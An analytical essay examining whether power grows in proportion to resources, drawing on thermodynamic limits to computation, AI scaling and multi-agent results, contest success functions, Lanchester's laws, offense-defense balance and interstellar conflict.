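A joule might also power more computation if a party uses it later, because Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature and the background radiation is getting colder as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that a civilisation which wants as much computation as possible should gather resources early, then shut down almost everything and wait. They call this aestivation, the term for an animal's summer sleep, and suggest it as a reason why we see no aliens.

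The background temperature will stop falling at about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, because the accelerating expansion means space will always contain some faint radiation. It will reach that level in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule would be enough for around 10^30 times as many erasures as it is now. A civilisation might have reason to start sooner, perhaps after 270 billion years, at about 10^-8 K. Below that temperature, most errors in its memory would come from quantum effects that further cooling can't reduce.

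Sandberg and colleagues argue that reversible computing wouldn't remove the incentive to wait, because even a reversible computer has to erase bits when it corrects errors or prepares fresh memory. They assume that the sleeping civilisation can keep its members to the plan and defend its territory.

If they are right, patience could matter far more than resource shares. A party that waited for the final temperature could perform 10^24 times as many erasures as a rival that used everything today, even if the rival had started with a million times the resources. Resources would still decide the outcome between equally patient parties.

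Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the hypothesis gets the thermodynamics wrong. They argue that a computer erasing bits uses up negentropy, the difference between a system's maximum possible entropy and its actual entropy. Erasing one bit of information uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky.

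Suppose a civilisation owns a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power a machine that erases bits, and the machine can put the resulting entropy into the cold rock. This can continue until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the rocks were from equilibrium at the start. The background radiation plays no part, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for it to cool.

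The civilisation loses by acting early only if it releases entropy into open space, beyond recovery. An ordinary Dyson sphere does this when it radiates its waste heat. On Bennett and colleagues' account, a civilisation seeking the most long-run computation would put the entropy into matter it controlled, and could begin at once.

Waiting does pay after a civilisation has used up every difference in temperature within its own matter. Suppose everything it owns is at 300 K and has a constant heat capacity, and the only colder thing left is the sky. The number of bits it can erase is then proportional to

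T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

where T_R is the temperature of its matter and T is the temperature of the sky. With the sky at 3 K, this comes to about 94. At 0.3 K, it is about 992, so waiting gives over ten times as many erasures. If the civilisation had already let its matter cool to 3 K, it would get almost nothing more by using each tiny further drop as it came. Dividing the cooling into twice as many steps makes each step worth only a quarter as much, so the total shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller.

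Even then, the civilisation could put off waiting by building an insulated container, trapping some of the background radiation inside and using that as its cold rock. It would have to wait only once it ran out of matter for containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives civilisations another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including cold, inert matter that would otherwise be worthless to them.

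Their reply is more convincing than the original proposal, because the universe contains much matter that is far from equilibrium. They warn that both calculations treat the background radiation as an unlimited place to put heat. If a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of it, both results may fail. But if the reply is right, a small party can't overtake a large one just by waiting, unless the large one wastes its negentropy.

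## What today's AI shows about compute and design

The physical limits don't determine how much a mind would gain from a better program or from more computing power (compute). Researchers can measure both gains in present AI systems, but those systems are far from technological maturity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At maturity, that cost would hardly fall. Present systems are therefore better evidence of how design and quantity interact than of the final values of d and a.

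### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a formula for predicting an AI model's performance from the resources that went into it. The best-known ones concern language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

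In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of the training compute, C, as long as nothing else holds the model back:

loss ∝ C^−0.05

Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

These returns look very poor, but the size of the gain depends on how one measures it. Suppose ten times the compute lowers the loss from 3 to 2.67. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token then rises from 5% to 6.9%, a gain of 39%. Over 100 tokens these gains multiply, so the larger model gives the correct passage a probability about 10^14 times as high. None of these is obviously the right measure of the ability to get one's way against opposition, so 0.05 can't serve as an estimate of the scaling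 exponent a.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been dividing their compute badly between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compares two models that took about the same compute to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. The gain came from design alone, so it raises d in the formula for power. Their scaling law also includes a floor on prediction error, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Close to that floor, extra compute barely reduces the error.

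### Compute and winning at Hex

In a contest, a more natural measure of ability is how often one side beats the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game where two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He used AlphaZero, which learns entirely by playing against itself, to train about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Each pair of snapshots he compared played 1,024 games, and a program that plays small boards perfectly set the top of the ability scale.

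The ratings are in Elo points, as in chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. Jones's rule of thumb is that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that such a result makes playing strength a power law in compute, and that other researchers found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. In the standard Elo formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the 500-point lead from ten times the compute means odds of 10^1.25, or about 18 to 1. If strength is the odds of winning, the exponent of the power law is therefore 1.25. Jones's rule of thumb, that twice the compute gives odds of 2 to 1, implies an exponent of 1.

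Jones noticed that a simple game produces the same two-thirds win rate. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player with twice their opponent's compute draws two-thirds of the numbers, so they win two-thirds of the time. He suggests that a Hex agent may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, but he treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

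Hex is the most direct evidence from present AI that an exponent near 1 is possible in a contest of skill. But the exponent falls to zero once both players are perfect, because neither has anything left to learn. Reaching perfect play on a 9×9 board took less than three hours on one graphics card. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed by seven. If that continued up to a 19×19 board, perfect play would need about 280 million times as much compute as on 9×9. Whether a mature civilisation would still gain from thinking harder about war or bargaining depends on whether those contests are more like the small board or the large one.

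Jones also varied how many positions an agent examined before each move. With ten times more training compute, an agent could play equally well using about 15 times less compute during play, until it was examining only one position per move. At that ratio, ten times more playing compute adds about 425 Elo points, which again gives an exponent close to 1.

However, a party needs training compute only once and can then copy the trained agent, while it needs playing compute for every move. A party that runs more copies therefore uses less training compute per copy, which favours large parties and pushes the exponent above 1. This advantage disappears if everyone can copy the same trained agents. The agents are then part of the shared stock of designs, and only running them still depends on a party's resources.

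### How fast designs improve

Researchers usually measure progress in the design of language models by how much less training compute a new model needs to match an old one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues as the source of the standard estimate, a reduction of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many standard tests into one scale to compare models that never took the same test. Its estimates of this progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

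Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold, a 16-fold annual gain to about 4,000-fold, and a 60-fold annual gain to more than 200,000-fold. The disagreement over the annual rate therefore greatly affects estimates of how much a better design is worth today.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI includes post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Its figure is also for catching up, or reaching a level that an earlier model had already reached, and it draws its trend through only the models that used training compute most efficiently. A developer who is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can often learn from the leader's work.

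Other causes could make the higher figure misleading. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Recent models also tend to reason at length before they answer. As in Hex, compute used to run a model can replace compute used to train it, so a model that thinks for longer can look like a more efficient design when it only uses less compute in training and more in answering.

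Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that training efficiency improves several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions would change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Data belongs to d in the formula because it isn't energy, matter or hardware. But a party can keep a good dataset to itself more easily than a good idea that fits in a few lines of code.

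All these estimates are based on the assumption that a better design multiplies the value of everyone's compute by the same amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that this is false for the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The LSTM, an older kind, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Other improvements, including a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, seemed to give about the same multiple at every scale.

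So d can depend on R. A party with little compute gains less from the transformer than a party with a lot, even if both know how to build one. This would appear as a higher exponent when the two parties are compared. The effect depends on the size of a single training run, so it would matter less at maturity if large and small parties all had enough compute for the largest run worth doing.

Compute also affects who finds the best designs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, and that researchers couldn't have found them in small experiments and then scaled them up. Until AI matures, then, a developer with more resources can also gain a lead in design. This makes it harder to tell from present AI whether a developer's success is due to its resources or its designs.

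### How fast designs spread

The proportional view holds only if designs spread to everyone. One test of this is how soon the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged on an index combining many tests by an average of four months since January. This was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

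The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for working out from photographs how furniture fits together. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests underestimate the gap, which is almost twice as large on tests with private questions. Doubling Epoch's average lag would give eight months.

This delay implies a rough difference in efficiency, given the estimates of progress. If designs improve threefold a year, a party four months behind is about 1.4 times less efficient. If they improve 60-fold a year, it is nearly four times less efficient, or about 15 times if the lag is eight months. These figures assume that the whole lag comes from design, but developers of open models may also have less compute.

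The same delay would matter much less as progress slowed. If designs improved by only 10% a year, being four months behind would mean being about 3% less efficient. At maturity the leader would have nothing left to discover, so everyone else would catch up as long as designs kept spreading. Today's AI is only weak evidence that they would keep spreading. Open models stay close behind because some companies choose to release them, and a leader in a contest for the future might release nothing. The comparison is also between groups of humans, so it can't show whether people could safely use a design obtained from a rival AI.

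### The software around the model

A party can get very different results from the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so that Astra can keep using earlier work.

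The 62.7% came from Astra's maximum reasoning setting and the 99.9% from a lower one. With both runs at maximum reasoning, the better harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third, from about $26,100 to $17,300. With reasoning switched off, Astra still got 96.7% in the better harness. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also improved a great deal, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes to the same two features.

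TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% was for the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, and the rest of its gain, up to 99.9%, came from a different harness. Some reports compare 99.9% with 7.8% as if the whole gain came from the new model.

It is hard to say how much this adds to d, because a score can't exceed 100%. In the runs where both harnesses solved a game, the better one used 49% fewer tokens, which makes it about twice as efficient. But on some games the Standard harness failed at every setting ARC Prize tried, so we can't put an upper limit on the advantage there. A party with twice the compute but poor software could easily lose to one with good software.

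More thinking also helped, but the results don't provide a usable scaling exponent. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum, even though the maximum cost less. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2%, twice its score at the low setting, at a cost of nearly $50,000. A plot of score against cost would suggest that spending more lowers Astra's score.

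The test also gives an idea of how far present AI is from a brain's efficiency. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. If only 1% of the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run went on electricity at the same price, that electricity would still power a human brain through about 280,000 games, far more than the test contains. Mature AI could well be more efficient than brains, since brains are nowhere near the physical limits.

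### Counting AI workers

A stock of chips is easier to picture as a number of workers. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI's hardware could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the hardware's daily output would equal that of about 80 million workers.

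But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a human one. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Denain and colleagues estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method they mention divides the available compute by a rough estimate of a brain's computing power and gives only about 100,000. These estimates cover only tasks that AI can already do, so they don't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

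Each calculation uses the same hardware, but the answers range from 100,000 to 80 million because the methods use different assumptions about how much compute one worker's output takes, and so about d. More recently, in October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips manufacturers will have shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of an efficient open one. The choice of model therefore changes the count at least tenfold.

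None of these counts is evidence about a. Each is calculated by division, so doubling the chips always doubles the number of workers. The counts don't show whether twice as many workers would achieve twice as much.

### Several agents on one job

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and small teams with the same total compute in 260 configurations. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse. But a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others followed the news and studied operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, agents that worked without communicating did 70% worse than a single agent. Teams with a coordinator also lost time there, because one agent looked up a recipe and another checked an inventory that everybody could already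 see.

This experiment shows how the best number of minds for a given budget depends on the job, which a party needs to know before it divides its resources among them. It doesn't measure the gain from extra resources, because the total was fixed.

Other experiments did add resources, but few found proportionate gains. In *AutoScientists* (2026), AI agents run scientific experiments in rounds, all working at once. The projected number of rounds needed to reach similar quality fell from about 26 with two agents to 10 with four and 8 with nine. Going from two agents to four more than doubled the speed, but going from four to nine raised it by only a quarter. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found almost no gain on jobs whose steps had to happen in order. Even on jobs that divided cleanly, teams were much slower than the division of work allowed.

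Larger teams can also be less efficient. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) increased team size from 10 agents to 20, and with most models the larger teams completed more tasks in total. But efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for teams running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, as agents struggled to deal with requests in time.

Agents built on the same model have a further problem, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then by a standard formula N agents are worth

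N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, ten agents are worth 5.3 and a hundred are worth 9.2, and no team is ever worth more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after an engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope as the group grows, works out what happens if the correlation falls as the team gets larger. If it falls in proportion to N^−β, with β between 0 and 1, the effective size of the team grows as N^β. If β is 1 or more, the effective size is proportional to N. For a party whose minds all work on the same question, β is therefore the scaling exponent.

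A party can raise β by making its agents differ from one another. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that identical agents repeated each other more as their number grew, while agents with different personas overlapped less and did better. How agents use their memory also matters. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent by 21% on one programming problem, but improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. On another problem, a team whose agents periodically discarded their earlier sessions finished 15% ahead of agents that kept them. Flaws in the design of current teams therefore explain part of the apparently low exponent, and better designs could fix them.

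Most of these experiments put several agents on one job, but a party with more resources usually has more jobs. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that a firm with twice the inputs can at least make twice as much of the same goods, but that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. At maturity, little research would be left to do, so the poor returns from adding research agents would matter less.

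### Which results bear on d and which on a

The harness scores, Chinchilla and the estimates of algorithmic progress all concern d. They show that parties with the same hardware can differ in efficiency by a factor of two and sometimes far more. They can't show how much of that difference would remain at maturity, because they all come from a period when designs were changing fast. The open-model lag is more relevant to that question, and it supports the proportional view as long as somebody keeps sharing designs.

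The Hex results and the experiments that added agents both give evidence about a, but the evidence conflicts. A single Hex player got stronger roughly in proportion to compute, up to perfect play, while teams working on one job mostly gained less than proportionally. The exponents for loss and the counts of AI workers give no evidence about d or a, because loss has no fixed relation to power and the counts are calculated by assuming proportionality.

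A better test would keep the design fixed, give two parties different total budgets, and let each divide its budget among as many agents as it liked before they competed. Trammell proposes a similar test for research, in which increasingly large groups of agents would work on one well-defined problem for a fixed time. He says researchers have barely studied how well such work can be divided among agents.

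## How resource advantages play out in conflict and bargaining

Even if the proportional view is right about capability, and a party with nine times its rival's resources is nine times as powerful, that party could get much more or much less than nine times as much out of a conflict. Economists predict the result with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from what both sides commit to the contest.

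The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one in 1980, to describe competition for political favours. If two sides commit R1 and R2, the first side's chance of winning is

p = R1^m / (R1^m + R2^m)

where m measures how decisive an advantage is. If one side commits 90% of the resources and the other 10%, the stronger side wins 75% of the time at m = 0.5, 90% at m = 1 and about 99% at m = 2. Outcomes match resource shares only at m = 1.

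The scaling exponent a describes how much power a party gets from its resources. It is separate from decisiveness (m), and the two multiply. If power grows only as the square root of resources (a = 0.5) but the contest is decisive (m = 2), their product is 1, so the side with 90% of resources still wins 90% of the time.

Some contests favour one side even when both commit the same amount. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, allow for this with a weight ψ between 0 and 1, which can represent better weapons or favourable geography:

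p = ψR1^m / (ψR1^m + (1 − ψ)R2^m)

A side with 10% of the resources has an even chance of winning only if some other advantage multiplies its odds by 9 when m = 1, or by 81 when m = 2.

The same formula can model lawsuits and lobbying, where resources buy persuasion instead of weapons. If a court is good at finding the truth, the formula gives more weight to the side that is right. At m = 1, a litigant whose case is nine times as easy to prove has even odds against an opponent with nine times the budget. Good courts can therefore protect a poorer party that has the stronger case, as long as the richer party doesn't control them.

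Rivals often settle without fighting, but Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that the likely outcome of a war still affects the terms. Suppose the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning everything, and a war would cost each side 5% of the prize. On average, the stronger side would gain 85% of the prize from fighting and the weaker side 5%, so both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger side between 85% and 95%. At m = 2, the weaker side's expected winnings wouldn't cover the cost of fighting, and it might accept almost nothing.

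### When the size of the lead matters

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides, so 9 against 1 gives the same result as 900 against 100. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R1 − R2)))

The parameter k measures how strongly a lead in committed resources affects the odds of winning. With k = 0.04, a side that commits 9 units against 1 wins about 58% of the time. With 90 against 10 it wins 96% of the time, and with 900 against 100 it is practically certain to win. If k stayed the same as both sides settled more of space, a constant 9 to 1 lead would become overwhelming. But k could also fall as the battlefield grew, and there is no evidence about its value in space.

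The two formulas also have different implications for peace. Under Tullock's formula, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. If both sides were unarmed, either could take the whole prize with a single weapon, so neither would stay unarmed. Under the difference formula, an unarmed side keeps some chance of winning. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 100 and k = 0.04. If neither side is armed, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That increase is worth 1, which is what the effort costs, and further units add less, so neither side gains by arming.

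One side may also submit. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first commits about 66 and the second commits nothing but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. Hirshleifer thinks a side that submits can realistically keep a share when losers have places to hide, information is poor and winners get tired. Tullock's formula suits an open battlefield where everyone knows where the enemy is.

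### Why poorer sides fight harder

Each side in a conflict chooses what fraction of its resources to put into fighting. The poorer side often chooses a larger fraction because it has less to lose by fighting instead of producing, and more to gain from what the other side produces. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argues that poorer or smaller contenders therefore often gain on richer ones.

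In a simple model of conflict, a poorer side can end up with as much as a richer one. Two sides divide their resources between production and fighting, then split everything they have both produced in proportion to what each spent on fighting (Tullock's formula with m = 1). If one side owns 60 units and the other 40, each does best by putting 25 into fighting. They produce 50 between them and get 25 each.

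If the richer side starts with 90 units of resources and the poorer side with 10, the poorer side doesn't have 25 units to put into fighting. It puts in all 10, and the richer side's best response is to put in about 22. The richer side then gets 68% of the output, although it started with 90% of the resources. The poorer side ends up with about 22 units, more than twice what it started with, while the richer side falls from 90 to 47.

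The effect weakens as conflict becomes more decisive. In this example, the richer side gets 83% of the output at m = 2 and needs an m of about 3 to keep 90%. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. The model also assumes that nobody's output is secure and that the richer side can't disarm its rival first. Where property is safe, the poorer side has no reason to spend everything on fighting.

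### Lanchester's square law

In some battles, numbers count for much more than proportionality implies. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose two armies of sizes A and B can all fire at each other, and each soldier in the first army disables enemies at rate α while each soldier in the second does so at rate β. Each army then shrinks at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

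dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βB. Both right-hand sides become −αβAB, so the left-hand sides must be equal:

αA × dA/dt = βB × dB/dt

The quantity αA² − βB² therefore stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, the first army still has soldiers when the second has none. So an army's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, as if a were 2.

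If 3,000 soldiers fight 1,000 of equal quality, the larger army destroys the smaller one and has √(3,000² − 1,000²), or about 2,828, soldiers left, a loss of about 172. The larger army fires three times as many shots at a third as many targets, so each soldier on the smaller side is nine times as likely to be hit. The smaller army would need soldiers nine times as effective to fight to a draw, and an army outnumbered 9 to 1 would need soldiers 81 times as effective.

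The square law applies only when everyone can fight at once. In a narrow pass where soldiers meet one at a time, armies of equal quality suffer equal losses, so an army of 3,000 would beat an army of 1,000 and have 2,000 soldiers left. A threefold advantage in quality would be enough for the smaller army to draw.

The larger army also has to stay together. If its 3,000 soldiers are split into ten separate groups of 300, the sum of the groups' squares is only 900,000, less than the smaller army's 1,000,000. The smaller army could defeat the groups one after another and finish with about 316 soldiers. Under the square law, a united minority can beat a much larger majority whose groups fight separately.

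As Hirshleifer notes, Lanchester's equations leave nothing to chance, so the stronger army always wins. This corresponds to an infinite m in Tullock's formula.

### Numbers and skill in real wars

Lanchester's equations describe many real battles poorly. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law closely to American losses on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily figures for Japanese losses, so he could not test the law's predictions for them. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes had daily data for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and reported in 2004 that none of the standard Lanchester laws fitted either battle well.

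Other studies find large differences in quality. The military historian Trevor Dupuy estimated in *A Genius for War* (1977) that German soldiers in the Second World War inflicted casualties at about a 50% higher rate than the British and American troops they fought. By the square law, that advantage would offset being outnumbered by about 1.2 to 1. The Allies' lead in resources was far greater than that, and Germany lost.

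The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that numbers and technology predict victory poorly unless one also knows how armies use their forces. Since 1918, successful armies have relied on what he calls the modern system, which combines cover, dispersion, suppressive fire and small units that can act on their own. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but they advanced in exposed masses against a deep defence. They lost several hundred tanks and gained a few miles of ground.

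Skill can also multiply the value of technology. In the 1991 Gulf War, fewer than one in 3,000 of the attacking coalition's soldiers died. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle attributes this to a combination of new weapons and Iraqi mistakes. He argues that better weapons alone wouldn't have produced such a one-sided result, because they were most lethal against troops who had failed to dig in or post guards properly.

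Biddle's work is evidence against the assumption that parties with access to the best methods are equally efficient. The modern system of tactics he describes was no secret, but many armies couldn't adopt it because it is hard to learn and some governments don't trust junior officers to act independently. Machines that can copy skills directly might avoid the difficulty of learning such methods. Humans who refused to delegate decisions to machines could, like those governments, be unable to use the best methods available.

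Large advantages in resources have been surprisingly indecisive over whole wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studies conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power. He reports that the weaker side won about 29% of them overall and 55% of those after 1950. In Tullock's formula, a 71% chance of winning with a 5 to 1 lead implies an m of about 0.55, and the same chance with a larger lead would imply a lower m.

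That figure probably understates how decisive resources would be in a fight with everything at stake. The stronger side often committed only a small part of its resources, while the weaker side was defending its home. Weaker sides that expected to be crushed may have surrendered without a war and so never entered the sample. The weaker side often won by holding out until its opponent left, which wouldn't work against an opponent that wanted the territory and had the resources to stay.

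### Attack and defence as both sides grow

A minority doesn't need to win a war if it can make itself too hard to attack. Its ability to do this may depend on how many resources both sides have, as well as on the ratio between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later.

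In one model of an invasion, an attacker can strike at any of 10 points along a border, and the defender doesn't know which. To break through at any point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there, and neither side can usefully fit more than one unit of force at a single point. The defender spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few points as possible.

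Suppose both sides have one unit. The defender has 0.1 at each point, so the attacker puts its whole unit at one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. The amount that gets through rises to 1.2 with two units each, but is back down to 0.8 with four. With five each, the defender has 0.5 at each point, which is enough to stop a full unit, so nothing gets through.

At that level the ratio of total forces no longer matters. An attacker with 45 units, nine times as many as the defender, still couldn't fit more than one unit at any point, so the border would hold. A minority could therefore be safe against a much richer rival, provided it had enough resources to cover every gap. But this models a single battle, and the richer side could keep attacking until the defender had nothing left. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that further rounds wouldn't usually change how the balance scales, though they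 haven't studied this in depth.

Software follows a similar pattern. An attacker looks for flaws that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If a program has 10 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker expects to have 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, and falls to zero if each finds all 10. An article in War on the Rocks describes zero usable flaws as the long-run result, and technological maturity would be a natural time for defenders to reach it. They would still be vulnerable to flaws added later and to agents with legitimate access.

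Missiles are different because growth in both sides' arsenals can help the attacker. Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles at a ship, and the defender fires two interceptors at each, with an 80% chance of success per interceptor. On average, four missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 40 get through, which could easily sink a ship that four would only have damaged. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to keep favouring the attacker here, because interceptors packed densely enough to stop every missile would probably get in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might avoid this problem, since they can hover in place and coordinate.

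The defender benefits from growth in the long run if it has an advantage wherever it is fully prepared and has enough resources to be fully prepared everywhere. Even then, staying safe could take a lot of resources. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that both do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need many arms to keep the peace and any wars are large.

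### Attacking across space

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how greater abundance could reduce conflict, the engineer Eric Drexler writes that defence can be stable even when parties have very unequal resources, so one party's wealth need not threaten another's security. He doesn't argue for this claim there and says the subject needs more investigation. If he is right, a small share of resources could still provide lasting security.

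Distance gives some support to his claim. An attacker has to transport its forces, while the defender's are already there. Suppose the attacker launches a fleet at speed v, using energy from home, and the fleet slows down with perfect engines that turn matter into light. Delivering one kilogram then costs at least

1 / (1 − v/c)

kilograms of matter and energy, where c is the speed of light. That is 2 kilograms at half the speed of light, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. An attacker with nine times the defender's resources that spent everything on a fleet travelling at 90% of light speed would arrive with slightly less than the defender had. At half the speed of light it would arrive with 4.5 times as much. Braking against the thin gas between stars could make the journey cheaper.

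A slower attacking fleet uses less energy but gives the defender more time to prepare. If a defender 10 light-years away can see the launch, it has 10 years' warning of a fleet travelling at half the speed of light, about 13 months at 90% of light speed, and 37 days at 99%.

An attacker that only wants to destroy its target doesn't have to slow down before arriving. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Planets are easy to hit because their orbits are predictable. A swarm of billions of solar collectors is much harder to destroy, since each collector can change course and one hit destroys only a small part of the swarm. Destruction gains the attacker no resources, so it would appeal mainly to a party that feared its rival or wanted that rival gone.

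The main counterargument is that attackers can concentrate their forces. An attacker with a thousand star systems could send fleets from all of them, timed to arrive together at one target. The target's allies might learn of the attack too late to help, because neither messages nor ships can travel faster than light.

Concentration could also help a minority attack a majority. Suppose the minority has 10 units of force, the majority has 90, and Lanchester's square law applies. If the majority has divided its force equally among more than 81 isolated places, the minority can defeat them one by one. At 82 places, for example, the squares of the majority's forces add up to about 99, just below the square of the minority's force, which is 100. But this ignores the force lost in travel. At 90% of the speed of light, the minority would lose nine-tenths of its force on the first journey.

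A party with everything in one star system has fewer places to guard than one spread over a galaxy, so a compact minority might be safer than its share of resources suggests. It might still be unable to defend against attacks from every direction. The physics of travel gives defenders a greater advantage against a rival that wants to seize their resources intact than against one willing to destroy them.

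### Threats to destroy the prize

A party too weak to win a conflict may still be able to leave everyone worse off. Christiano considers a minority with 1% of the resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, it keeps 99% when the threat is a bluff and nothing otherwise. A majority that cares only about its expected share should give in if it thinks refusing carries more than about a 49.5% chance of destruction.

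The majority can't usefully copy this strategy. It could threaten to destroy everything unless the minority surrendered its 1%, but it would risk 99% to gain 1%, whereas the minority risks 1% to gain 49%. Having little to lose makes the minority's threat more believable, which reverses the usual effect of resources on power.

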